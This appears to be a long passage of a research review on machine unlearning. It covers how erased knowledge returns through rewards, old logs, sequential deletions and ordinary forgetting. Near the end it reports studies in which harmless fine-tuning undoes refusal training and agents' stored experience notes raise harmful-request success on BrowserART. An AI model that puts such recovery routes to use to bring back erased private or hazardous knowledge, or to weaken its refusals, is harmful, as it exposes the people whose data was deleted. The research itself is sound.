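The Llama model unlearned with NPO nearly doubled its accuracy when it reconsidered its answers, without any training. Reconsidering did not help the original model, so the gain probably came from knowledge that the unlearned model still had but did not show in its first answer. The RMU model stayed near chance, but Pan and Wang found that RMU also made models less responsive to corrections, so they suspect that it made the models more rigid rather than erasing the knowledge more deeply.

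If a model that uses test-time training showed a similar rise, the prompt or the update could have caused it. To tell which, researchers would have to run the unlearned model on the same prompts with its weights frozen, and run the reference model on them both with and without updates. Running the updated models once with their weights reset and once with updates carried over would then show whether recovery accumulates.

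### How rewards amplify rare answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so an update can strengthen erased knowledge even when the developer has supplied no documents. For this to happen, the model must still give the erased answer some of the time, and the reward must favour it.

Suppose the reward is 1 for the erased answer and 0 for any other. The average reward then equals p, the probability that the model gives the erased answer. For a model that can adjust this probability directly, an average training step is

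change in log-odds = η × p × (1 − p)

where the log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), a measure that rises as p rises, and η is the step size. The factor p appears because the model can learn only from answers it actually produces. With η at 1, the number of steps needed to bring the erased answer up to 50% depends heavily on where it starts:

| Starting probability of the erased answer | Steps to reach 50% |
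|---|---|
| 30% | 4 |
| 5% | 26 |
| 1% | about 110 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 0 | never |

When an answer is already rare, making it ten times rarer means recovery takes roughly ten times as many steps. Unlearning that only lowers the answer's probability therefore delays recovery without ruling it out. Recovery also speeds up as it proceeds. An answer that starts at 5% takes 14 of its 26 steps to reach 12%, so early tests could miss the trend.

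The idealised step assumes that the model gives a very large number of answers per update. In practice, a rare answer may never come up. If it has probability p on each try, the chance that it appears at least once in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in 10,000 and users ask 10,000 relevant questions a day, the answer has about a 63% chance of appearing each day, so a busy product can produce answers that a laboratory test with one try per question would miss.

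LUNAR is an unlearning method that redirects a model's activations so that it responds that it doesn't know the answer. In an informal experiment, after LUNAR had erased a set of invented legal contracts from Llama-2-7B, the model gave the erased answer about 5% of the time on a single try. With sixteen tries per question, it gave the answer at least once for about 30% of the questions. If every question had had the same 5% chance, the figure would have been 56%, so the chances were evidently uneven, with a few answers easy to elicit and many much harder.

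Reinforcement learning then raised the single-try rate to about 60%. That is twice the share of questions the model had answered in sixteen tries, so training also brought back answers that had been too rare to appear in those tries. But the reward compared each answer with the erased text, which gave the model far more information than a user's approval normally would. The experiment also had no reference model, and the reward could have taught some of the facts to a model that had never known them.

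The reference model matters because trial and error can teach new facts. On a four-option question, a model that knows nothing still picks the right answer a quarter of the time, and reliable rewards will quickly teach it that answer. The unlearned model has little or no advantage over the reference model, so a rise in both models' scores isn't recovery. An exact date of birth is much harder to guess. There are about 29,000 days in 80 years, so a model that guessed evenly among them would need more than a thousand times as many steps as one that still gave the right date 5% of the time. Recovery through rewards should therefore be easiest to detect on facts that are hard to guess.

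### When users would reward the erased answer

Whether live feedback favours erased knowledge depends on the product. Someone who asks about a private individual will probably approve of a correct answer. A programmer using a coding tool will accept a useful passage of erased code, having no reason to know that the model was meant to forget it. Users who can't tell a correct answer from an invented one will reward both equally, so the outcome depends only on the model's existing preferences.

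Rewards can also expose erased knowledge even if no one approves an answer that contains it. For example, an unlearned model might answer a question with "I don't know" 90% of the time, give the erased fact 5% of the time and invent an answer the other 5%. Users dislike the non-answers, so training cuts them to 50%. If the remaining probability is shared in proportion, the erased fact and the invented answers each rise to 25%. The reference model would also say "I don't know" less often, but it would only give more invented answers.

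This resembles the rebound force that Huang and colleagues describe, in which training lowers the probability of whatever the model currently produces. Unlearned models may be especially prone to it, because users give poor ratings to the outputs that unlearning leaves behind, such as refusals, evasions and garbled text.

A developer could try to build the erasure into the reward by penalising the erased answer whenever it appears. The same formula then applies in reverse, and because of the factor p, the penalty weakens as the answer becomes rarer. Lowering the answer's probability from 5% to 0.1% takes nearly 1,000 steps, as many as a reward would need to raise it back to 5%. The penalty applies only to answers the model gives, so it suppresses the knowledge rather than removing it.

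### Logs from before the erasure

Products that learn from use keep records of what users asked, what the model answered and how people reacted. These records can still contain knowledge that has been removed from the model. Suppose a developer erases a person's details from a model in June and, in July, fine-tunes it on the best-rated conversations since January. Any of those conversations in which the old model correctly described that person would train the model on the erased details again, even though the developer had removed the original documents.

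Whether this counts as recovery depends on which logs the reference model learns from. If it trains on the same logs as the unlearned model, it learns the same details and the gap between the two models stays small. But a model that had never seen the person's data would not have produced those conversations. If each model learns from its own logs instead, the unlearned model learns details that the reference model never does.

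The risk depends on the training method. Behdin and colleagues point out that Cursor Tab's method can use only feedback on the current model. In a system that follows this rule strictly, logs from before an erasure could do harm for only a few hours. They could do harm for much longer in a system that is periodically fine-tuned on months of selected conversations.

Old feedback can also survive in a separate reward model, which many developers train on past ratings and use to score new answers. If users rated the erased answers highly before the deletion, the reward model may still give them high scores, which would satisfy one of the two conditions for amplification. Deleting the person from the language model and the logs would not change those scores.

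Saved transcripts also weaken the protection that resets provide. A test-time-trained model may return to its starting weights after every session, but if erased knowledge comes back during a session, the model's answers containing it remain in the transcript. Later fine-tuning on transcripts would put that knowledge back into the permanent weights.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a broader version of this problem in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, their survey of 683 papers on AI agents that learn from experience. Information that is harmless where it first appears can cause trouble when the system stores, summarises and reuses it elsewhere. Blocking one bad output doesn't deal with the copies and summaries made from it. The researchers found little evidence on how to repair those later versions, or on what happens when a repaired system starts adapting again.

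A developer can search the logs for an erased name and delete the matches. This works better for personal records than for subjects such as virology, where relevant text may contain no distinctive terms. Logs that contain someone's details need cleaning even if the model never learns from them, since the logs are also a record of that person.

### Which systems learn from live use

Chen and colleagues reported in October 2026 that the parameters of deployed language models mostly stay fixed. Agents can still improve with use by saving notes, tools and procedures outside the weights. An unlearned fact saved in a note can still reach the model through its prompt, but deleting the note prevents this.

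The figures for Cursor Tab come from a 2025 account that Behdin and colleagues cite. Little public information exists on how many other language products train on their users' reactions. Their other commercial case is a system for assigning drivers to passengers, not a language model, which the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed in 2021. The system updates its estimates from the outcome of each match. They describe it as the first documented system of its kind in ride-hailing to keep learning this way after release. With it, Lyft completed millions of additional rides a year and earned more than $30 million in extra annual revenue.

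Behdin and colleagues favor continual learning because the world differs from any training set. A system's own actions change its surroundings, as when assigning a driver moves that driver to another part of the city. Conditions also change for outside reasons, such as the season, and goals can change, for example when regulators impose new rules. Users keep producing situations that no finite training period could have covered. Behdin and colleagues argue that freezing a system that already receives a measure of its performance wastes that information and only postpones the need for retraining.

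They accept that some tasks don't need continual learning. For example, researchers have solved checkers, so further training can't improve a perfect checkers program. They also quote the Lyft developers as saying that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Lyft tested its system extensively before releasing it everywhere.

Frequent updates could both help and complicate unlearning. A deletion request changes what the developer wants from the model, and a system that updates every two hours could in principle act on it the same day, while a company that releases a model every few months might leave the information in place until the next version. But the fast system would also update the model a dozen or more times over the following day, so the results of an unlearning test that took a day to run would apply to weights no longer in use.

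## When later deletions undo earlier ones

When a company carries out deletion requests one after another, nothing in the usual procedure protects the earlier deletions. For a second request, the company trains the model on a new forget set and a slightly smaller retain set, neither of which contains the data from the first request. The company has already deleted that data, so it can't use it in the new training run or to check that the first deletion still holds.

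Park, Shin and Woo (2026), in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, name two things that can go wrong. Forgetting reversal means that the model recognises erased data again after a later deletion:

accuracy on forget set t after deletion t < accuracy on forget set t after deletion t + k

Knowledge erosion means that accuracy on retained data falls as deletions accumulate:

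accuracy on retain set t after deletion t > accuracy on retain set t + k after deletion t + k

Here t numbers the deletions and k is at least 1. Both inequalities compare the model with its own earlier state, so forgetting reversal counts as recovery only if the reference model doesn't improve by as much.

### Three deletions in a row

Park and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They then erased three classes in each of three phases, and averaged the results over three choices of classes. They tuned each method's settings in the first phase and kept them for the other two.

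NegGrad is gradient ascent on the forget set. Boundary shrinking trains the network to give each forget-set picture the nearest wrong label. SalUn trains on random labels but changes only the weights that matter most to the forget set. SSD changes weights that matter to the forget set but not to the retain set. SAFER is Park and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Classes erased in phase 1, after phase 1 | The same classes, after phase 2 | Retained classes, after phase 1 | Retained classes, after phase 3 |
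|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0% | 0% | 76.6% | 77.2% |
| SAFER | 0% | 0% | 75.7% | 77.3% |
| SalUn | 1.3% | 16.1% | 72.0% | 71.6% |
| SSD | 6.1% | 6.2% | 68.5% | 37.9% |
| Boundary shrinking | 12.9% | 45.3% | 63.2% | 51.7% |
| NegGrad | 16.3% | 68.8% | 64.3% | 64.7% |

The reference model stays at 0% because a network that never saw a class during training doesn't use its label, so any rise above 0% is recovery. After phase 2, the NegGrad network recognised the classes from phase 1 about as often as the classes it was supposed to keep (68.1%), so the second deletion had completely undone the first. The standard deviation between runs was large, about 17 points for NegGrad and 20 for boundary shrinking, but even the low end of that range is far from zero.

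SSD had the opposite problem. On VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs, accuracy on the erased people stayed at 0% in all three phases, but accuracy on everyone else fell from 85.5% to 23.2% and then to 2.0%. Testing only on the erased people would not have revealed this drop.

On CIFAR-100, training only on the retain set, which relies on catastrophic forgetting, also kept accuracy on previously deleted classes at 0%. It was less reliable at erasing newly deleted classes, leaving 8.8% accuracy on those deleted in phase 3.

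### Keeping erased classes below the rest

A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. SAFER works on the margin between scores:

margin = score of the original class − highest score among the other classes

If the margin is negative, the network picks some other class. To make it negative, SAFER trains the network towards an invented target for each forget-set picture. The target gives every retained class a random share of the probability and every erased class zero. The gradient for an erased class's score equals p, the probability that the network currently gives that class, so training keeps pushing the score down as long as p is above zero.

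The zeros also cover classes from earlier deletions, so each new deletion pushes those classes' scores down again without needing the old pictures. However, it does so only on the new pictures. Park and colleagues' proof sketch shows that the margin becomes negative for a picture the network trains on. Their evidence that the margin stays negative for the old pictures comes from experiments.

A second part of SAFER protects the retained classes by keeping the network's internal features similar within each class and different between classes. This part alone scored only 0.39 on CIFAR-100 after three phases, where a score of 1 means the network matches the reference model's accuracy on every test set. Adding the margin raised the score to 0.998.

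Privacy requests rarely ask a company to erase a whole class. Park and colleagues tested a more typical case on MUFAC, a set of face photographs sorted into eight age groups. They erased 20 people per phase while the network's task remained predicting age. A network can often guess the age group of someone it wasn't trained on, so the right score for an erased person isn't zero. After phase 1, SAFER scored 71.9% on the erased people and the reference model scored 73.7%. After phase 2, SAFER scored 76.0% on those same people and the reference model scored 61.7%, so SAFER had gone from 2 points below the reference model to 14 points above it. Both scores varied by about 7 points between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In a longer, five-phase test, SAFER's overall match with the reference model stayed above 0.8 and did not keep getting worse.

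A negative margin describes only the network's outputs. Park and colleagues found that SAFER's internal features resembled the reference model's more closely than the other methods' did, but they didn't test whether further training on retained data would bring the erased classes back.

### How repeated deletions run out of room

*On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* offers a theory of why long sequences of deletions go wrong. Plasticity is a network's ability to keep changing in response to training, which here means its ability to keep forgetting.

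The argument is easiest to follow in a model with one weight w, which predicts w × x for an input x. Its error is e = w × x − y, where y is the correct answer. One step of gradient ascent on half the squared error changes that error to

new error = (1 + η × x²) × e

where η is the step size. If η × x² is 0.05, each step makes the error 5% larger. After 60 deletions of similar items, the error would be almost 19 times its original size.

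In a model with many weights, the same growth occurs along any direction that successive forget sets share, provided that the forget data pulls harder in that direction than the retain data does. A model whose weights kept moving this way would soon be useless. If it is to stay useful, training has to counteract the growth, and it can do so in two ways:

- **Forward failure:** later updates avoid the shared direction, so new deletions that depend on it no longer work well.
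- **Backward failure:** later updates push back along the shared direction, which cancels part of the earlier deletions.

The proof covers only the growth, and the argument that this growth leads to the two failures is plausible but unproven. The proof also applies only to linear models and to networks that stay close enough to their starting weights to behave like linear models. The growth doesn't happen if the retain data pulls hard enough along the shared direction.

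The researchers tested five unlearning methods on a long sequence of requests using Tiny-ImageNet, another picture collection. When each request covered a random 1% of the training pictures, accuracy on the last forget set was on average 33.2% higher than when the same method handled a single request. All five methods became worse at lowering accuracy on the forget sets as requests accumulated.

This result is weaker evidence of failed unlearning than it looks, because it is compared with the result after a single request instead of with the reference model, which would also label many of the random pictures correctly. Some of the rise could be because later requests caused less excess forgetting.

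The tests that erased one whole class per request don't have this problem, because a reference model wouldn't recognise a class it had never seen. SalUn erased the new classes well, but most classes erased between roughly the 35th and 60th requests later became recognisable again. Training on random labels without SalUn's restriction on weights also showed clear backward failure. MUNBa, a method that treats forgetting and retention as two sides in a bargaining game, showed both failures. The record of which old classes returned comes from a single run.

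The researchers also measured how each update moved the weights. In forward failures, the updates shrank over time, and the share of each update along the main shared direction fell towards zero. This fits the theory, but the measurement may exaggerate the effect because the researchers calculated the shared direction from the updates themselves. The large early updates influenced that direction most, so small later ones would tend to match it less well in any case. Around the requests where old classes returned, the updates swung back and forth along the shared direction, as the cancelling account predicts.

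They call the phenomenon pervasive, but some combinations on CIFAR-100 are exceptions. When each request covered random images, two methods damaged the network too much for the theory to apply. Other methods erased too little, even on a single request, for a decline to show.

How soon this would matter depends on how often a company processes deletion requests. A company that processes them daily would reach its 35th deletion in five weeks, while one that processes them monthly would take almost three years and would probably have replaced the model by then. Park and colleagues' results are more pressing in both cases because NegGrad failed on the second deletion.

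### Deletions that pull in opposite directions

*CATA*, short for conflict-averse task arithmetic, attributes the return of erased knowledge to deletions that change the same weight in opposite directions. Its experiments use CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and can classify a picture by choosing the best-fitting label.

For each request, the program fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the forget set, which strengthens the knowledge to be erased. It then reverses the sign of the resulting task vector (the change in the weights) and keeps only the largest changes. For each weight, it adds up the changes from all requests so far and averages those with the same sign as the total. It multiplies this average by 0.7 and adds the result to the original weight.

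Suppose three deletion requests call for changes of −0.4, −0.2 and +0.3 to one weight. A plain average is −0.1, so the third change cancels much of the first two. The total is negative, so CATA drops the +0.3 and averages the other two to get −0.3. The third deletion then depends on its changes to other weights.

In one test, the researchers erased five ImageNet classes, one at a time, from a mid-sized version of CLIP. Accuracy on the first class fell from 64% to 0% after its deletion. With plain averaging, it rose back to 16% by the fifth deletion, while with CATA it stayed at 0%. The scores move in steps of 2%, which suggests 50 test pictures per class, so 16% would be eight pictures. On a larger version of CLIP, one erased class returned from 0% to 8% with CATA. Accuracy on retained classes fell by about five points on the mid-sized model and by less than two on the larger one.

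The same experiments show that severe damage to a model can look like reversal. After five deletions with LIP, another unlearning method, accuracy on the first class was 74%, higher than before it was erased, but accuracy on the retained classes was 0.01%. The model had probably begun to give most pictures the first class's label, so the 74% doesn't show whether it could recognise that class.

CATA starts from the original weights every time, so no deletion acts on weights that an earlier one changed. The final weights also don't depend on the order of the requests, and *ICCU* (2026), a paper on language models, lists this order independence as a requirement for continual unlearning. However, the company has to keep a task vector for each request and the original model, which still has all the knowledge the company was asked to delete. Reversing a vector's sign gives the main weight changes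 that come from training on the deleted data, so the vectors may also be sensitive.

### Whether language models show the same

Language models suffer knowledge erosion. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), four deletions of MUSE news articles with SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, cut the score for retained knowledge from 0.475 to 0.298. With an extra training term that separates the model's internal representations of forget and retain text, that score fell only from 0.423 to 0.410. But forgetting weakened from one request to the next, and the forget score (higher is better) dropped from 0.839 to 0.604. This resembles forward failure, though four requests are too few to establish a trend. When the extra term was reduced to 0.3 of its weight, the retained score fell to 0.061.

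The evidence that later deletions undo earlier ones is more limited. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) reports that GPT-2, an early language model, tended to relearn forgotten content over three deletions with one baseline based on gradient ascent. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) split one forget set into five requests for a model that handles pictures and text. Later requests only "mildly affected" the earlier forgetting with every method tested, while accuracy on retained knowledge gradually fell.

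Erosion can also hide reversal. If a language model has lost the ability to answer questions, its answers can't show what information it retains until further training restores that ability. This may have happened with the Yi-6B model described earlier.

The longest sequences come from Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, who carried out up to 300 deletions on five language models with up to 14 billion weights. Plain gradient ascent had badly damaged Llama-3-8B after only 25. They blame overlapping requests, instability from one update to the next and accumulated drift in the weights. Their method, FIT, has a step for each:

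1. **Filter out repetition.** The program compares each piece of a new request with past requests. It skips a close match unless removing that piece noticeably changes the model's loss on the request. "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" look alike, but each contains a name that has to go.
2. **Choose a method for each request.** The program measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the input. Where the response is weak, it uses the aggressive method of training on random labels. Where it is strong, it uses NPO with a penalty that protects retained knowledge.
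3. **Change only some layers.** The program switches off each layer in turn to see how much the loss on the request changes, then updates only the layers that matter most.

The third step is a compromise, since too much drift wrecks the model and too little leaves the knowledge recoverable. On Llama-3-8B, FIT scored up to 0.09 higher on forgetting and 0.08 higher on retained ability, on scales from 0 to 1, than two earlier methods for continual unlearning. Both scores measure closeness to the reference model, so they penalise both too much and too little forgetting. But the forgetting score pools all the requests so far, so if the first 20 deletions had come undone by the 300th, good scores on the other 280 could have masked it. Forgetting weakened under every method when Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on retained or unrelated data, though it weakened least under FIT.

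Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning*, suspect that when a deletion weakens the channels that carry the erased knowledge in a language model, other channels can take over. A channel is one of the numbers in a layer's output. In sequences of 20 deletion requests, only a small share of the channels most relevant by the 16th request had also been most relevant to the first requests. But each request targets different data, so some of this shift may reflect the change in content.

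Their method, TFR-Net, leaves the weights frozen and multiplies each channel by a number between 0 and 1, called a mask. It decides which channels to weaken with a priority score that is, roughly,

priority = average risk × (1 + bonus for repeated high risk) / (1 + instability)

A channel's risk is high when it matters more to the forget set than to the retain set. A channel gets high priority if it scores high on request after request, and low priority if it scores high only once.

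The "recover" in the network's name refers to lost capacity, not erased knowledge. Repeated deletions switch off more and more channels, so TFR-Net partly reopens those that help with retained data and have shown little connection to any forget set. If performance on retained data then drops too much, TFR-Net restores the masks from before the request. On that description, such a deletion might not take effect at all, which would be a serious problem for a company legally required to carry it out.

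After 20 requests to erase arithmetic questions, TFR-Net's accuracy on them was 0%, compared with 36% for the recent method ASU and 90% for RMU. RMU averaged 66.4% on tests of retained general ability, and TFR-Net averaged 51.9%. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives about 50%, TFR-Net ended at 55% and the other methods between 65% and 80%. These scores combine all the requests, so they don't show whether material from the first ones returned.

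TFR-Net is designed to suppress information with masks and leave the weights unchanged, so setting every mask back to 1 would restore the original model, including everything users had asked the company to erase. *CURaTE* also leaves the weights unchanged. It stores a numerical summary of each deletion request, compares every new question with the stored summaries and refuses to answer if one is close enough. A new request only adds an entry to the store, so it can't undo an old one. But a question worded differently enough to avoid a match would still reach a model that contains the information.

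## Ordinary forgetting: what fades and what comes back

Neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they train on something new. A developer might therefore hope that a model in constant training will eventually lose unwanted knowledge without any unlearning step, as long as later updates leave out the unwanted data.

Forgetting in neural networks is well established. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) first demonstrated it in simple networks, which forgot much of one dataset after even a little training on another. McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting catastrophic because it was much worse than in people. It happens because a training step that reduces error on new data often raises error on old data that depends on the same weights.

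For this to work as erasure, the forgetting must reach the particular facts the developer wants gone, and those facts must not come back.

### How quickly memorised examples fade

In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) measured how long a trace of individual examples lasts. They trained pairs of models, one on a dataset with a few extra examples and the other, the reference model, on the same dataset without them. Both models then continued training without the extra examples, while the researchers checked how well a privacy attack could tell the two models apart.

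For speech and language models, the extra examples were canaries, which are invented secrets that researchers plant in training data. The researchers ranked each canary against every other possible secret of the same form, according to the model's loss, and calculated

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

If there are 16,384 possible secrets, a canary ranked first has an exposure of 14, and one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1. In a speech model trained on each canary 20 times, average exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 within 10,000 steps of further training, which made the canaries about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, average exposure was about 2, slightly above the level for canaries the model had never been trained on.

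A language model with 110 million weights reached the guessing level within 10,000 steps, but its exposure started at only about 2, so it had little to forget.

Repetition slowed the fading. In an image classifier, the attack's precision took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70% for examples shown ten times, but was already below 70% after 200 steps for examples shown once. Unusual examples also faded more slowly than typical ones. Both effects are a problem for privacy requests, since the records that most clearly identify someone are often unusual, and a well-known fact may appear on thousands of web pages.

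Waiting also brings diminishing returns. In the simple case of a model that only estimates an average, Jagielski and colleagues proved a limit on how well anyone could detect an early example. That limit is inversely proportional to the number of later steps, so halving it takes another 1,000 steps after the first 1,000, but another 100,000 after the first 100,000.

They also found that forgetting depends on what the observer knows. In a small experiment, an attacker who knew the whole training set and its order could replay the training with and without the example. After 95 more passes through the data, that attacker could still tell, 97% of the time, whether the model had seen the example. Ordinary training had hidden the example's influence among random variations without cancelling it.

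Larger and more recent models don't fade steadily either. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) reports that exact recall dropped steeply over the first ten updates on new examples and then declined slowly, yet the models still recalled some examples almost perfectly after 100,000 updates. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares three stages of DFM Decoder's continued pretraining. On Common Pile, a large collection of openly licensed text, only 6 of 30 differences in copying between earlier stages and the final one were statistically significant, and they had no consistent direction. Copying from the newer training collection grew at every stage.

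### Lower accuracy can leave a trace

Accuracy depends only on whether the model's chosen answer is right. Suppose a model gives the correct name a 60% probability, and later updates reduce this to 20% and raise a wrong name to 30%. Accuracy on the question drops from 100% to 0%, but the correct name is still the model's second choice among thousands.

Jagielski and colleagues make the same distinction. A model can lose accuracy on a whole category while still carrying detectable traces of individual examples, or it can lose those traces and stay accurate because it has learned the general pattern.

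*Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example of the first case. The researchers fine-tuned models on a series of tasks and collected questions that the models had once answered correctly but now got wrong. They then used an automatic search to find irrelevant text to add to the prompts, which restored the correct answers for more than 90% of these questions without changing any weights. But the search looked for text that would make the models produce part of a correct solution, so the text itself may have supplied some of the answer. Running the same search on a model that had never learned the tasks would show how much.

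Savings are a more general way to detect a trace. The term comes from memory research and means the reduction in effort needed to relearn something, compared with learning it for the first time. For unlearning, one can calculate it as

savings = 1 − (steps the unlearned model needs / steps the reference model needs)

In the toy model from earlier, unlearning cut a shared gate to 0.1 but left the erased item's stored value at 5. Suppose a developer trains the model directly on that item, with a learning rate of 0.01 and both numbers free to change. It reaches 90% of the correct output in 8 steps. A model with an open gate and a stored value of 0 needs about 50, so the savings are roughly 85%, although both models would have failed a test before this training.

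Savings can grow with practice. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a network learned ten visual tasks and kept returning to the earlier ones. The retraining a task needed to reach the target accuracy fell roughly as a power of the number of times the network had trained on it, and by the end the network hardly forgot the first task. If language models behave similarly, a fact repeated thousands of times in pretraining should be slow to fade and quick to relearn.

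### Forgotten material that returns

A model can stop reproducing a text and later reproduce it again without further training on it. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) followed passages that appeared only once, early in the pretraining of two language models. At successive points in training, they gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the real one. The counts rose and fell with no overall trend, so passages were memorised about as often as they were forgotten.

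Adding random noise to the weights could also bring back passages that seemed lost. Like rounding, noise contains no information about them, so their return is good evidence that the weights still stored something. Duan and colleagues suggest that later training acts mostly like this noise, changing the output while leaving the memory in place.

However, most passages were never memorised, so the result applies to a small and unusual group. One printed example is a website disclaimer full of stock phrases, which a model could partly reproduce from other sites. The researchers removed passages that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with other training text, but shorter overlaps may have remained.

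In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught models 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from Enron's published emails. They then trained the models on Wikipedia text, which lowered recall of 100 test addresses. Later fine-tuning on name–address pairs that included no genuine private records raised it again. For comparison, the researchers applied the same weight changes to a reference model, a copy that had gone through the same training without the 100 test pairs.

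| GPT-2 Medium | Recall before the later fine-tuning | Recall after it |
|---|---|---|
| Had learned the 100 test addresses | 42% | 63% |
| Had never seen them | 13% | 13% |

The second model could guess some addresses because many contain the person's name. Its score didn't change, so the 21-point gain depended on what the first model had learned earlier. In another test, recall rose from 42% to 57% even though the later data contained none of the correct answers and no people from the original training or the test. Ordinary training on Wikipedia had therefore made the addresses harder to retrieve without removing them.

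Recall didn't keep rising with more rounds, and GPT-2 Medium's fell slightly, from 63% after the first round to 60% after the third. The effect also weakened sharply when the researchers paired names with random addresses, so it may rely on patterns linking names to addresses. *The Janus Interface* (2023) had already shown that fine-tuning could recover personal details a language model seemed to have forgotten, but its method trained on real private records.

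Deliberate unlearning held up better in this experiment. After a strong dose of NPO, recall was 32% both before and after the same kind of fine-tuning. After a moderate dose, recall was 71% and barely changed with fine-tuning. These results show resistance to only one type of update, and NPO lost some of its effect in the earlier experiments on unrelated tasks. The strongly unlearned model also still recalled more than twice as many addresses as the model that had never seen them.

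Repeating the same sequence of data can bring knowledge back too. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned Pythia, a family of open language models, on 100 news articles in a fixed order. The model took ten training steps on each article before moving to the next, and went through the whole sequence five times. During the second pass, its loss on the first article rose until about the 60th article and then began to fall. By the time the first article came round again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery and measure it with

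recovery score = (peak loss − loss just before the article returns) / (peak loss − loss just after the last training on it)

If the loss was 0.5 after training, peaked at 2.5 and fell to 1.3 before the article returned, the score would be 0.6.

The articles never appeared together in a prompt and had no systematic overlap. Repeated training in a fixed order made articles that were close in the sequence behave alike, so a gradient step on one reduced the loss on its neighbours. The effect grew with model size, from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order on each pass.

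Most training pipelines shuffle their data, so they should be less exposed to this effect. But Behdin and colleagues point out that the data reaching a deployed system can follow daily and seasonal patterns, and a product that learns from each day's use would train on data partly in that order. If a developer deleted one document from a repeating cycle, the model would still train on the neighbouring documents, which might restore what it had learned from the deleted one. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, since they kept every article in the sequence.

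### Losing what developers want to keep

The same updates can also weaken behaviour that developers want to keep. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported this in their 2023 paper, *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Li, Chen and colleagues cite it alongside *Privacy Collapse* (Goel and colleagues, 2026), which reports that harmless fine-tuning can make a model worse at judging which personal details it may share in a given setting.

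In the experiment by Łucki and colleagues, ten harmless biology examples undid about four fifths of the effect of refusal training. Test-time training can also weaken refusals.

Refusals may be especially easy to forget because ordinary training data gives a model so little practice at them. Bank forms and arithmetic exercises contain no dangerous requests, and every example teaches the model to do what the user asks. Almost any update, by contrast, gives the model some practice at grammar and general knowledge.

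Skills that later data doesn't use can fade in the same way, as the tasks in the pseudo-forgetting experiment did. A developer could probably restore a lost skill with less training than it first took, for the same reason that suppressed knowledge is easy to recover.

Developers have tried for years to prevent this kind of loss. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, slowed down learning on the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks. Their method adds a penalty to the training loss:

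total loss = loss on new data + (λ/2) × sum over weights of [importance × (weight − old weight)²]

The penalty for changing a weight increases with the weight's importance, so the network learns the new task mainly with its less important weights. With this penalty, networks learned a series of handwriting tasks and several Atari games while keeping their earlier skills.

For an unlearned model, the outcome depends on what the developer counts as an earlier task. In the toy model, the penalty would keep the gate closed only if the calculation marked the gate as important to the unlearned behaviour. If a developer measured importance only on general skills, the penalty could protect weights that also store suppressed knowledge, while leaving the weights that suppress it free to change.

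Efforts to reduce forgetting make it less useful as a way to remove unwanted knowledge. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines whether forgetting is partly a side effect of poorly organised internal representations. If it is, models with better representations would forget less, and unwanted knowledge would be less likely to fade.

### Agents that store experience outside their weights

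An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay fixed. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on seven language models carry out harmless tasks and save notes on what they learned. The agents then looked up relevant notes while handling harmful requests. On BrowserART, a safety test for agents that use a web browser, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose with all seven models. It went from 37% to 50% with GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

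The notes mostly explained how to complete tasks, which seems to have made the agents more inclined to act than to refuse. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o's rate was 38%, almost the same as without notes, so the longer prompt did not explain the effect. Adding notes about refused requests reduced the harm but made the agents refuse harmless tasks too.

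Nothing overwrote the refusal training, so this isn't catastrophic forgetting. A developer could restore the agent's earlier behaviour by deleting the notes, which wouldn't work if an update had changed the weights.

### Does late training wear off first?

Unlearning and refusal training both happen late and take far less training than pretraining. Many researchers suspect that behaviour learned this way wears off sooner than knowledge from pretraining. If they are right, continued training will tend to undo unlearning before it removes the knowledge that unlearning was meant to erase.

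Deeb and Roger's results support this, since pretraining knowledge came back more readily after unlearning than most of the fine-tuned birthdays did. The passages Duan and colleagues tracked also persisted through long stretches of pretraining after a single exposure.

Jagielski and colleagues found a possible mechanism. When they cut an image classifier's learning rate to a tenth partway through training, the model forgot examples seen just before the cut more slowly than examples seen after it. Each step before the cut had moved the weights ten times as far as each later step, so the later steps overwrote less of what the model had learned from the earlier examples. Developers usually fine-tune at lower learning rates than they use for pretraining, so pretraining knowledge would also fade more slowly than knowledge learned during fine-tuning.

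After training by gradient descent, the weights contain only the total of all the changes, with no record of when each one happened, and the next update acts on that total. Jagielski and colleagues found that an example's position in training had little effect on how fast it was forgotten, except near the cut in the learning rate. They also concluded that the most recently seen examples are the most vulnerable to privacy attacks, the opposite of what one would expect if late learning were always forgotten first.

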